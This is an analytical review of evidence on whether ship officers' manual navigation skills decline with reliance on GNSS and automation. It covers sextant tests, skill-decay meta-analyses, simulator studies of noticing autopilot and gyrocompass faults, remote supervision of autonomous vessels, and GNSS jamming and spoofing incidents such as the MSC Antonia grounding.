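In *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills* (2026), Leclerc and Obeng tested 34 serving seafarers aboard their ships. The group included six cadets and eight captains. Between them they had trained in ten countries, and they averaged 14 years at sea. All held STCW certificates and said they had learned to use a sextant.

The test had three tasks. The first was to label nine parts of a sextant in a picture, choosing from 14 names. The second was to pick the three errors, from a list of nine, that a user can correct by adjusting the instrument. For the third, the investigator brought a real sextant with one mirror a quarter turn out of adjustment and asked each person to correct it.

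One person named all nine parts, and 13 named four or fewer. Ten handed back the second test blank. All 34 declined the third.

The written results are better than they look. Only two of the 34 people correctly placed the vernier scale, which is used for reading fractions of a degree, so the picture or the wording may have been at fault. Seven people scored eight out of nine, and at least six of them must have missed only the vernier. Without that label, seven or eight people would have had full marks instead of one. In the second test, all 24 people who gave an answer picked all three true errors. They lost marks by ticking false ones as well.

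The refusals are harder to interpret, because the paper gives no reasons for them. Some people were probably afraid of failing. Others may have been busy or seen nothing to gain from performing for a stranger. Thirteen of the 34 refused even though they had said they used a sextant at least once a month. Either they had exaggerated how often they used one, or they turned down a task they could have done.

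Naming the parts of a sextant is also a poor test of whether an officer can take a sight, because remembering a term such as "index arm" is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing it well. The observer must bring the image of the sun or a star down to the horizon, read the angle, note the time and work out a position from tables. An error of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) in the angle puts the position off by about a nautical mile.

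Even a perfect test of sight-taking would not have shown decline, because nobody had recorded what these people could do when they qualified.

### Does frequent use do harm?

Scores showed no clear relationship with age, rank, years at sea or reported use of the sextant. Leclerc and Obeng report correlations of about 0.06 to 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and none is statistically significant. They conclude that the findings challenge the assumption that experience and practice preserve skill.

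A sample of 34 is too small to support that. A correlation would have to reach about 0.34 to be significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time. The results table for rank is also identical to the one for frequency of use, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The paper describes a plan to compare scores with the time since each person last used a sextant, which is the comparison most relevant to skill decay, but it reports no result.

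The paper's discussion also suggests that "excessive or continuous use" may weaken retention, because frequent users stop paying attention to the finer points. But only one of the 34 participants used a sextant every week, so the paper has almost no data on heavy users to support this claim. Its analysis also found no significant link between use and scores in either test.

A similar claim, that junior officers outperformed senior ones, rests on figures that cannot be right. The paper reports that second officers averaged 9 on the parts test and masters averaged 1. But only one person scored 9, and there were seven second officers. Nobody scored zero, so the eight masters could average 1 only if each of them scored exactly 1, and only four people in the study did. The reported means look like individual scores read off a graph.

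### How fast other skills fade

Psychologists have measured skill decay properly in other kinds of work, by testing people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 such results from 53 articles. It found almost no loss within a day, but a loss of more than one standard deviation after a year. An average performer who lost one standard deviation would fall below about 84% of newly trained people. But half of the results covered gaps of a week or less, and only three covered more than a year.

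*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) covered only training relevant to workplaces. The average loss was smaller, at 0.38 standard deviations, and did not grow steadily with the length of disuse.

The newest and largest analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. When people did not use a skill, they lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, has nearly identical figures and gives the predicted losses in standard deviations. The percentages in the table follow from these losses if scores are normally distributed.

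| Time without practice | Loss of accuracy | Newly trained people whom an average performer would still beat on accuracy | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 | 32% | 0.33 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 24% | 0.52 |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 12% | 0.90 |
| 24 months | 2.12 | 2% | 1.66 |

This table is a poor guide to how quickly a navigator's skills will fade. The length of disuse explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results and 5% of the variation in speed. Much of the rest depends on the task and on how people learned it. Accuracy faded more slowly on real tasks than on artificial laboratory ones, and more slowly still when people had occasional chances to practise. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, medicine and sport, and military and transport tasks together supplied only 66 of the 829 accuracy results. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in practice studied were longer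 than a year, whereas an officer may go ten years without taking a sight.

How much a skill fades also depends on its kind. Tatel reports that Arthur and colleagues found mental tasks faded more than physical ones, and that older reviews concluded people remember how to do something better than they remember facts about it. A navigator might therefore forget the names of an instrument's parts before forgetting how to use them. But working out a position from a sight is mostly mental, so it may be the first part of the job a navigator forgets.

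People also relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. In one of the earliest studies, a researcher called Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. He and others who tried similar experiments started below their old level but regained it in less time than they had first taken to reach it. Someone who gets ten attempts in a test therefore relearns during it, and the average score doesn't show how bad the first attempt was. A test for navigators should mark the first fix separately, because the ship depends on that fix if GNSS fails near a shoal.

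### Fixing a position without GPS

*Modern Navigation Challenges Case Study Based on Students' Practices* (Kerbrat and Pietraszkiewicz, 2025) describes a more realistic but unplanned test. In March 2025, 34 third-year students from Gdynia Maritime University were training aboard the research ship Horyzont II when jamming disrupted GPS in the Gulf of Gdańsk. They had studied theory for two and a half years.

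On 8 March, nine students were on the bridge in poor visibility. The ship's speed and direction from GPS no longer matched its log and compass. The students were busy following the route on ECDIS and did not notice the mismatch until the instructor and the officer of the watch pointed it out. When they learned that the GPS receivers would be switched off, they were confused and asked how to carry on. After several minutes of explanation, they navigated correctly by radar, landmarks and buoys. A different group reacted in much the same way a week later.

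These students could fix a position once someone told them to, so their initial problem was that they didn't recognize the fault and had no plan. But a second episode did show poor manual skill. With the ship at anchor and GPS working normally, students plotted radar fixes on ECDIS that were well away from the true position. They had rounded or mistyped distances and bearings, found the crossing point of the lines incorrectly, or failed to compare the new fix with the previous one. These errors all pushed the fixes to one side, so averaging more fixes taken in the same way would not have cancelled the errors.

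Kerbrat and Pietraszkiewicz interpret this as a "gradual decline" in manual position fixing compared with previous years, but they give no scores for any year and do not say how many students made the mistakes. A student's poor fix is evidence of incomplete learning rather than lost skill. Each student may also have assumed that somebody else was checking, since there were eight or nine students on the bridge and professionals were in charge.

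Qualified officers do not clearly do better. In Pipchenko and colleagues' simulator exercise, few officers coped without a satellite position on their first attempt, but again there is no earlier score for comparison.

### Collision rules, a skill in daily use

The international rules for preventing collisions are a useful comparison because officers apply them on almost every watch. If officers are also weak on these rules, disuse is very unlikely to be the cause.

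Navigators' manual skills are weak in places. Mohovic, Mohovic and Baric (2016), in *Deficiencies in Learning COLREGs and New Teaching Methodology for Nautical Engineering Students*, put 34 questions on the rules to 1,538 people, just under half of them professional seafarers. Respondents had unlimited time and could look up the rules. More than 90% of answers were correct for questions on keeping a lookout, judging the risk of collision and acting to avoid one, but fewer than 70% were correct for questions on safe speed and on restricted visibility.

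The three best-understood rules were also the ones that ships had most often broken in 14 collisions investigated by MAIB. This is weaker evidence than it seems that officers fail to use what they know, because two ships can hardly collide without somebody misjudging the risk or acting badly. Mohovic and colleagues make much the same point themselves.

A simulator exercise separates knowledge from performance better. In *Why do ships 'zig' when they should have 'zagged'?*, Window (2023) had pairs of qualified officers, some of them experienced masters, meet another ship near Gibraltar in three-mile visibility. The two officers had equal authority and could not communicate with each other. They could have passed a mile clear, but only one pair in 26 did. Afterwards, every officer scored 100% on multiple-choice questions about the relevant rules.

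The ban on communication explains some of this. In 22 of the runs, one officer countermanded or cancelled the other's action, which would rarely happen on a real bridge. The ban less easily explains why every pair applied the wrong rules. They followed the rules for ships in sight of each other, although the other ship was hidden by poor visibility and the rule for restricted visibility applied. All of them could answer questions on that rule when they were told what the situation was.

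Experience seems to help with harder cases. Heffernan and O'Mahony (2025), in *A comparison study of senior and junior deck officers' interpretations*, interviewed six newly qualified officers and six master mariners from the same Irish college about three encounters. The groups did about equally well on the simple encounter. In an encounter with several ships and a fishing fleet, all six masters reached sound decisions, while only two of the new officers assessed it fully and correctly. This fits the idea that people keep and improve the skills they practise. But the difference could also arise because weaker officers never become masters, or because the interviewers counted confidence, including tone of voice, when they graded the answers.

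Confidence can be a poor guide to skill. Bury, Saeed and Khalique (2020), in *Simulator-based learning, the Dunning-Kruger effect*, asked 124 trainees to rate their own ability on a five-point scale before and after a five-week course. Assessors thought the trainees had improved, but 51% of the trainees rated themselves higher than the assessors did at the end of the course.

### No before-and-after measurement

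We found no study that tested the same merchant officers' manual navigation when they qualified and again after years of relying on GNSS and ECDIS. We also found no such study of manual ship handling, although the US Navy has checked its own officers' ship handling. Training centres or shipping companies may hold unpublished records.

The closest thing to a repeat measurement is a pair of surveys on the collision rules. Mohovic and colleagues cite a questionnaire that 438 working mariners answered in 1990, with error rates of up to 90% in some situations. A smaller survey in 2002 gave similar results. The surveys don't show how any individual's knowledge changed, but they suggest that some of the gaps existed before most ships had electronic charts.

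A proper test need not be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of half a standard deviation, a researcher who tests the same people twice needs roughly

(2.8 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 31 people,

if individual changes are about as widely spread as the scores themselves. Half a standard deviation is close to the loss of accuracy that Tatel predicts after three months, although real navigational skills may well fade more slowly. The 34 seafarers in the sextant study would have been enough. The officers would need to log every manual fix they took between the two tests, so that the researcher could tell disuse from mere passage of time. An employer or a college would probably have to make the practical part compulsory, since volunteers can do what all 34 did and decline it.

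## Simulator experiments on noticing automation faults

An officer on watch has to notice that something is wrong before responding to it, and tests of manual skill don't measure this step. Researchers can study it directly in simulators by putting a person in charge of an automated ship, introducing a fault without announcing it, and seeing whether the person notices.

### A drifting gyrocompass

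*Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024), from Newcastle University, reports the most informative of these experiments. Fifty people, ranging from cadets who had not yet been to sea to second officers, each completed three 20-minute exercises alone on a simulated bridge at a marine college in South Shields. The ship was a bulk carrier heading due north on autopilot at 14 knots. Participants also had paperwork to complete, as officers on watch often do.

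In one exercise, set at midnight, the rudder stuck 7.5° to starboard after 11 minutes. In another, the gyrocompass began to drift after nine minutes, by 3° a minute, up to 20°. The autopilot followed the faulty compass, so the ship turned while the heading display and radar kept showing 000°. Participants could detect the fault only from indirect signs: moving clouds, other ships in unexpected places, the clicking of the magnetic compass, and a second gyrocompass they could switch to. The third exercise had no navigational fault, only a fire alarm that rang every 90 seconds during a routine test. Participants chose the order of the exercises.

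An off-course alarm sounded about four minutes after the rudder fault and about seven minutes after the compass fault. Chan watched each participant by camera and counted a fault as noticed when they reacted to it.

| | Stuck rudder | Drifting gyrocompass |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted before the alarm | 26 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Reacted after the alarm | 19 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Never reacted | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
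| Reacted, among those still unaware when the alarm sounded | 79% | 17% |

The last row shows that most people responded to the rudder fault and very few to the compass fault. In both exercises an alarm indicated that the ship was off course, and people had at least four minutes left to respond. The difference is probably due to what they saw when they checked. When the rudder stuck, the turning indicator froze for seven minutes, but the radar still showed the turn. When the compass drifted, the heading display read exactly 000°, which made the true alarm look false.

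Chan concludes that navigators find it harder to recognise an automation fault than a mechanical one. That may be true, but there is a simpler explanation: the main displays showed the mechanical fault and hid the automation fault. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Navigators might miss a stuck rudder just as often if no display showed it.

The compass fault was not small. If the heading stayed 20° off once it had drifted that far, the ship was about 0.6 nautical miles from its line when the exercise ended, 11 minutes after the fault began. A constant error of 1° would take about two and a half hours to do the same. (Chan gives the alarm's limit as one mile off track. The ship could not have strayed that far before the exercise ended, so the alarm probably responded to the 20° change of heading.)

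Only six of the 50 participants followed what Chan regarded as the correct and safest path to a diagnosis, which included asking for a test of the steering gear and checking the backup gyrocompass. Thirty-five of the other 44 never noticed the fault, and nine noticed it but did not trace it properly. Those who noticed it often took manual control, brought the ship back on course, and then handed it back to the autopilot. Unless they also switched to the other gyrocompass, the ship continued to follow the faulty one.

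### Rank, age and missing knowledge

All the qualified officers noticed the stuck rudder, but half the second officers and half the third officers missed the drifting compass. Only 30% of all participants noticed the compass fault, so the cadets must have done worse. Rank seems to help, though not enough to be reassuring. The fastest reaction to the compass fault, at 213 seconds, came from a second officer who had taken a management-level course in navigation equipment. One person's result is not evidence that the course works, and Chan later compared training programmes in a separate experiment with 60 participants.

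The thesis is inconsistent about age. It describes younger participants as less competent, and four of the five people who missed the stuck rudder were 21 or under. But people aged 22 to 29 noticed the drifting compass more often than people of 30 and over, and Chan says there that age is a poor guide to fault-finding. Age, rank and education also rise together in this profession, and a sample of 50 is too small to separate their effects. The overall figure of 30% is itself compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 44% among similar people.

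The scores do not show whether the 35 people who missed the fault lacked the knowledge to find it or had it but did not use it. Skill decay could hardly explain why the cadets who had never been to sea missed it. Chan also interviewed 16 maritime professionals, many of whom complained that training paid too little attention to diagnosing faults in equipment such as ECDIS and the autopilot. If they are right, some of the officers who noticed the fault but did not check the backup gyrocompass had probably never learned to do so.

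### Steering by hand and watching the autopilot

Everyone in Chan's experiment supervised an autopilot, so the results do not show whether people would have noticed more while steering by hand. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, although they did not introduce a fault. Their participants were 16 students in Berlin with no nautical qualifications. After a training session, each took a simulated 75-metre cargo ship along two routes in a Danish fjord, steering by hand on one and using the autopilot on the other.

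The researchers froze the simulator three times on each route, hid the view and asked the students about the situation. Some questions tested perception, such as how many ships were close by. Others tested understanding, such as the ship's position, or prediction, such as the direction of the next turn. Half the students also had a heavier load of side tasks, which included memorising a four-digit number and recalling it a minute later.

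Students scored lower on autopilot than under manual steering, and lower with the heavier workload. The two effects added together, so the autopilot did not compensate for the extra work by freeing attention. It lowered scores most on questions about the future (how far away the next turn was and which way the ship would go there). It had no significant effect overall on the other two groups of questions, although students on autopilot were worse at counting nearby ships. They were better at naming the buildings on shore, a control question unrelated to navigation, so they were still looking out of the window but paying more attention to the scenery.

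This result partly reflects an ordinary division of labour, since a person steering by hand needs to know the next turn to make it and a person watching an autopilot does not. But an overseer who does not know when the ship should turn cannot notice that it is turning at the wrong place, which was the first mistake on the Aratere. Experienced officers may keep track of the route out of habit even when the autopilot is steering. Müller-Plath and colleagues had found no systematic difference between students and professionals in earlier research, but they recommend repeating this experiment with experts.

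### Advice from a computer

An autopilot carries out a plan made by someone else, while newer systems also suggest plans. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied one such system in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*. It recommends changes of course or speed to avoid other ships, and assumes that those ships will hold their own course and speed. Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them students, worked through three traffic scenarios, some with the system and some without, and then discussed it in group interviews.

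The navigators generally liked the system, especially a function that plays a manoeuvre forward to show how the traffic might develop. One compared it to having a "co-pilot". They quickly dismissed advice that conflicted with their own plans early in a scenario, sometimes as dangerous, but seemed more tolerant of later advice that did not fit their plans if they had agreed with the system at first. Misplaced trust could plausibly develop this way, because a system that usually gives good advice would then receive the least scrutiny when it finally gave bad advice.

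The evidence for this comes from interviews, and the researchers did not count how often navigators accepted a dangerous suggestion. No participant had started with a negative attitude to such systems, though some worried that other navigators would take shortcuts and that vital skills would disappear. *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) draws on several projects with 65 bridge officers in all, but these also relied more on qualitative evidence than on measured performance.

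### One operator and three ships

Some developers want to move the overseer ashore, where one operator might eventually supervise several ships. The main controlled test of this idea is Veitch, Alsos and colleagues' *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned 32 navigators and video gamers to supervise one ship or three, for 5 or 30 minutes, with 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, and with or without a decision-support system.

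Each participant had to intervene twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to detect the event before taking over. The handover tested how participants responded to a warning, while the takeover also tested whether they recognized a fault.

Participants performed worse when they had less time, no decision support, or three ships to monitor instead of one. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers performed better overall.

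That last result does not show that experience at sea is useless. Five factors with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If each person had one combination, every comparison was between two groups of 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between such groups, the difference must be roughly

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 16) ≈ 1 standard deviation.

The experiment could easily have missed a smaller but still useful advantage for navigators. It also had no two-ship condition, so it shows that three ships were harder than one but not how many an operator can manage.

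The finding on boredom is limited in a similar way, because the longest monitoring period ended at about the point where attention would be expected to decline, based on the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited.

The time limits may be the most worrying part. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which taking control could be expected to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. An operator with only 20 seconds may therefore have no time left to steer, and a ship at 14 knots covers about 140 metres in that time. For merchant ships, the paper cites survey estimates by Wróbel and colleagues that run to minutes when they include walking to the controls and understanding the situation. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, addressed the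 same question using expert judgement, which is useful for planning but can't replace measuring how long people take.

Christensen and colleagues propose having an AI model choose a cautious manoeuvre, or hold the ship in place, until the operator takes over. They knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a Norwegian trial with three vessels per operator began in February 2026, after earlier stages with one and two. The ships still had bridge crews aboard. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a good safety record would not show that the operator could have managed without those crews.

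### Does it help to show the system's reasoning?

Several navigators in the Swedish study called the advice system a "black box" and wanted to know how it reached its suggestions. Researchers call such insight into a system's reasoning transparency. To test its effects, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, 2024). Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected navigators' awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. It concludes that transparency is an important condition for supervising a system safely.

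Transparency should help most when the system's reasoning is faulty. If the system has overlooked a fishing boat, a display of the ships it has taken into account gives the navigator a chance to notice the omission. Transparency helps much less when the reasoning is sound but the input is false. In Chan's compass exercise, a perfectly transparent autopilot would have shown an ordered heading of 000°, a measured heading of 000° and no need for a correction, so a second compass would have been more useful to the officer than an explanation.

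### Why people miss faults

One explanation is that people supervising automation look at their instruments less often. Chan saw participants yawn, check their phones and become absorbed in the paperwork, and those absorbed in it often missed the change of course. The Berlin students' poorer count of nearby ships also fits this explanation. A camera can show that someone's head is down, but not which instruments they read when they look up. Most of Chan's participants glanced at the radar, which displayed the false heading. Checking it more often would have helped little, so their choice of instrument probably mattered at least as much as how often they looked.

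Chan attributes the missed faults to automation complacency and, following earlier research, defines it as a decline in people's ability to detect an automated system's malfunctions. That definition makes the explanation circular, since it amounts to saying that people missed faults because they had become worse at detecting them. Complacency can explain the missed faults only if it means checking the system less than the risk justifies, and judging this requires some idea of how much checking is justified.

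A simple model gives one. Suppose that a check costs *k* in time and attention, that faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, and that each hour with an undetected fault costs *c*. An officer who checks every *T* hours leaves a fault undetected for *T* ÷ 2 hours on average, so the cost per hour is

*k* ÷ *T* + λ*cT* ÷ 2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k* ÷ λ*c*).

If equipment becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer, so an officer who checks a tenth as often may be acting sensibly. Near a shoal, *c* is much larger and the interval should be shorter, so an officer who keeps checking at the same relaxed rate there is complacent.

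None of these experiments tested whether people checked less often than they should have. The best evidence for complacency is therefore that the Swedish navigators tolerated later disagreement, which at least links trust to earlier good performance. Chan's results are consistent with complacency but would look much the same if the participants had not known which instrument to compare.

The other common explanation is that someone watching an autopilot can lose track of where the ship is and what it will do next, and must work this out again before taking over. Someone steering by hand keeps track because every action depends on it. The clearest support comes from Müller-Plath and colleagues, who found that automation had its largest effect on answers to questions about the ship's next movements. The poorer performance with 20-second windows in the remote-supervision experiment also fits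 this explanation, although a shorter time limit would hurt even an operator who had kept track fully.

### How the set-up affects the results

Some features of Chan's experiment probably raised the 30% figure and others probably lowered it, so it is not an estimate of how many officers would notice a drifting compass at sea.

| Feature | Likely effect on the share who noticed |
|---|---|
| Two navigational faults in an hour | Higher, because people who have met one fault expect another |
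| Cameras and microphones on the bridge | Higher, because people take more care when they know someone is watching |
| Exercises of 20 minutes | Higher, because fatigue and boredom had little time to develop |
| An end point 11 minutes after the fault | Lower, because anyone slower counted as a failure |
| Paperwork handed out by the researcher | Lower, if participants thought it was part of the test |
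| A simulated ship | Lower, because wind, motion and shifting sunlight were missing or weaker |
| No lookout | Lower than on a bridge with two people |

The rarity of real faults is especially important. Only about half of Chan's participants said they had ever experienced an automation fault on a bridge. However, the exercise lasted only 20 minutes, so someone who meant to make the compulsory compass check later in the watch would have run out of time.

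The difference between the two faults is more reliable than either percentage, because the same people faced both under nearly the same conditions. Facing the stuck rudder first should, if anything, have made them more alert to the compass fault.

The other experiments have their own biases. The Berlin students soon learned which questions to expect, so their awareness was probably better than it would have been on a real voyage. In the remote-supervision experiment, the takeover always followed the handover, which reminded operators that the automation could get into difficulty, so they probably detected the second event sooner.

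A more realistic test would use full four-hour watches and make faults rare. Giving 50 people one such watch each would take 200 hours of simulator time, four times as much as Chan's three exercises. If only one watch in five contained a fault, observing 50 faults would take 1,000 hours.

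## Satellite jamming as a test of crews at sea

Satellite positioning faults, which researchers can use only sparingly in a simulator, have become common in some real waters. Since at least late 2024, signal interference by armed forces and others has repeatedly caused crews in the Black Sea, the Baltic, the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf to lose their satellite position or receive a false one. Each incident is an unplanned test of what a crew does when automation fails, but unlike a simulator exercise, it usually leaves no public record of what the officers noticed or did.

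### Jamming and spoofing on the bridge

Satellite signals are so weak when they reach a ship that a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. If the jamming is strong enough, the receiver has no position to report and alarms sound. The officer has to deal with the alarms, but at least knows that GPS has been lost. A spoofed receiver continues to show a position, but a false one. According to The Nautical Institute's *Taking action*, its speed and course will be wrong too. They may still agree with the false position, so the display can look consistent.

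The most deceptive method is the "carry-off attack", which the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO describes in *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025). The transmitter sends signals synchronised with the genuine ones, gradually raises their power until the receiver follows them instead, and then shifts the position it reports. The receiver never loses its signal and the position never jumps. The European Space Agency reports that Trinity House, an English lighthouse authority, showed in North Sea tests that false signals could change a ship's displayed position without setting off any alarm.

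If a false signal moves the reported position sideways at half a knot, a ship under track control will leave its planned line while the display still shows it there, as happened on the Royal Majesty. After a four-hour watch, the ship will be two miles out of place. An officer who has lost GPS must find another way to navigate, but an officer receiving a false signal has no obvious reason to. Even suspicion may not be enough to prompt a change, because mariners still find the precise position on an ECDIS compelling when they suspect it is wrong, as Shaw (2025) observes in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*.

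Much of the spoofing that ships have met is far cruder. A tracking company estimated that false jumps in ships' positions averaged 6,300 km in early 2025 (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Near the Strait of Hormuz, ships have appeared to sail in circles. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told Scientific American that this may be the default pattern of some cheap devices (*Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*). But jamming can be subtle, because a partly jammed receiver may show a slightly wrong position rather than none.

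### The scale of the interference

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology made the first global estimate of this interference in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), using the positions that ships broadcast through AIS. They predicted each ship's position from its earlier movement and flagged any report that was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They counted an episode when at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour were flagged. They then looked for places where several ships had episodes at the same time, to distinguish regional interference from a broken transmitter or a ship falsifying its own position to evade sanctions.

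The data covered more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Of these, 2,663 (about 0.7%) had at least one episode, including some ships with broken transmitters or faked positions. The median episode lasted 40 minutes, but 213 of the ships had 20 or more episodes. The researchers found 31 zones of shared anomalies. In 13 of them, outside reports or known conflicts supported spoofing as the cause, and in nine more the pattern was distinctive enough to be strong evidence by itself. The evidence for the other nine was weaker.

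These are minimum figures, as Raymaker and colleagues point out. The false position in the half-knot example would be only 3.7 km off after four hours, so their method would miss it. The study therefore mostly counts spoofing that an alert officer could hardly overlook, and omits the kind most likely to deceive one. It also excludes jamming. The data cannot measure how well crews responded, because a ship whose officers are steering safely by radar broadcasts the same false position as one whose officers believe it.

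The Gulf crisis of 2026 affected many more ships at once. *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (Couronne and Malsang, 2026) reported in March that jamming had affected about 1,000 ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman since the US-Israeli strikes began. By November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) put the number at up to 1,000 a day. Ships are vulnerable partly because their equipment is old. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Humphreys explains that many receive only the original civilian GPS signal, which is easy to jam or imitate. A receiver limited to that signal's frequency still meets IMO's equipment rules, according to INTERTANKO. The Georgia Tech researchers had already found persistent spoofing in the Strait of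 Hormuz more than a year before the war.

### What captains reported

In October 2025 the Royal Institute of Navigation (RIN), a British learned society, invited mariners to describe anonymously how they had coped with satellite interference (Royal Institute of Navigation, 2025). It published the results in January 2026. Of the 271 respondents, 212 had experienced interference, but this is weak evidence of how common it is among seafarers in general, because the survey was aimed at people who had already met it, according to Crew Mirror's *RIN's Survey to Explore Maritime GNSS Interference Challenges*. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports that 57% of respondents were masters and 61% came from tankers. That makes about 154 masters, which is hard to reconcile with the "300 vessel captains" in the announcement that GPS World's *RIN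 report* carried.

Of 245 mariners, 42% reported that interference had a moderate effect on their workload and nearly 33% a large one, according to The Navigator's *GNSS interference, workload and fatigue* (2026). The survey also asked what they had done about it, and more than 60% of the 241 answers involved calling somebody else, whether the master, an engineer to check the equipment, a seaman to steer while the autopilot malfunctioned, or another person to silence alarms. One respondent wrote "No actions possible", because everyone aboard already had a watch to keep.

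This is a shortage of people rather than skill. An officer who can plot an excellent radar fix still can't do it while steering by hand and working out which of eight alarms is sounding. Practice should make the fix quicker, but someone else would still have to steer. The length of the disruption also matters. In the Persian Gulf, more than half of the encounters affected the ship for many hours or for over a day, whereas the median episode in the Georgia Tech data lasted 40 minutes. The mariners in the Gulf counted jamming and its effects on their equipment, as well as false positions. An extra officer can come to the bridge for 40 minutes without much trouble, but loses sleep if the disruption lasts a whole day.

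Respondents seemed only slightly more worried about missing spoofing than jamming. 20% were not confident that their equipment could easily detect jamming, and 27% were not confident that it could easily detect spoofing. The gap should probably be wider, because mariners who have met only crude spoofing may think it is easy to detect, and mariners can't report false positions they never noticed.

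Respondents mostly wanted information and equipment, with 67% wanting a warning before entering an affected area, 50% better equipment and 35% a way to isolate GNSS from other systems. The survey also found that 22% wanted to know how to reset the receiver and have permission to do it, which is a gap in training but hardly one in traditional navigation.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on its way from Sudan. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* rightly describes the spoofing as suspected, although later accounts often treat it as the established cause.

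The interference is well established. The day before, a British naval reporting centre had received several reports from the Red Sea of disruptions lasting hours. gCaptain reported that a tracking company, Pole Star Global, had compared AIS positions with a satellite image and attributed a group of false positions south of the ship to likely interference. The best evidence comes from Raymaker and colleagues, who report that in January 2025 the recorded positions of the bulk carrier Charmous and at least 11 other ships had jumped onto the same kind of false straight track near Port Sudan, at a latitude that matched the Antonia's to the fifth decimal place.

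It is less certain that the interference caused the grounding. The companies that said it probably did were working from tracking data, and there seems to be no published account from the bridge or official investigation report. The ship's owner had not replied when Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* went to press. One false position in that data was about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The officers could hardly have believed it, so it is unclear why they ran aground.

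A smaller error may have misled the crew before the large ones appeared. They may have recognised the fault but been unable to fix the position another way in time, in which case more practice at radar fixes might have helped. They may have been too busy with alarms to try, in which case an extra officer might have helped. Or the autopilot may have reacted to the false data, which different equipment might have prevented. Without the bridge recordings, we cannot tell whether the crew in the best-known grounding of the period lacked skill.

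Safety4Sea (2026) lists two more accidents linked to interference, the grounding of the Meghna Princess in December 2024 and the collision of the Adalynn and the Front Eagle in June 2025. Even if interference caused all three accidents, they are few compared with the hundreds of ships that RIN says it affects daily. At 300 ships a day, the seven months from December to June total about 64,000 ship-days, or one accident for every 21,000 ship-days. Most affected crews evidently avoid accidents. But on an unknown share of those days, the ship was in deep water or the errors were too large for the crew to believe, and smaller accidents may not have made the news.

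### An hour off Long Beach

A milder but better documented episode occurred late on 29 January 2026, when seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, radioed the local traffic service that they had lost GPS. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), by a former harbour pilot and the president of a foundation concerned with backups to GPS, reconstructs the event. AIS tracks from at least seven ships showed jumps, and one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Another ship's AIS transmissions stopped for nearly an hour. All the affected ships reached port safely.

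Aircraft and fixed reference stations ashore recorded anomalies in the same hour, so the interference is beyond reasonable doubt. The Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward think it was a test at the Point Mugu sea range, though they say the data does not make this certain. The Coast Guard publishes a schedule of such tests, but many mariners may not have known about this one.

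Seven crews noticed the fault and reported it, which was the first part of the test. The test was easy because the night was clear and the errors were obvious. The record doesn't give the number of ships that lost GPS and said nothing, so it is impossible to calculate what share of crews noticed.

### What skill can recover

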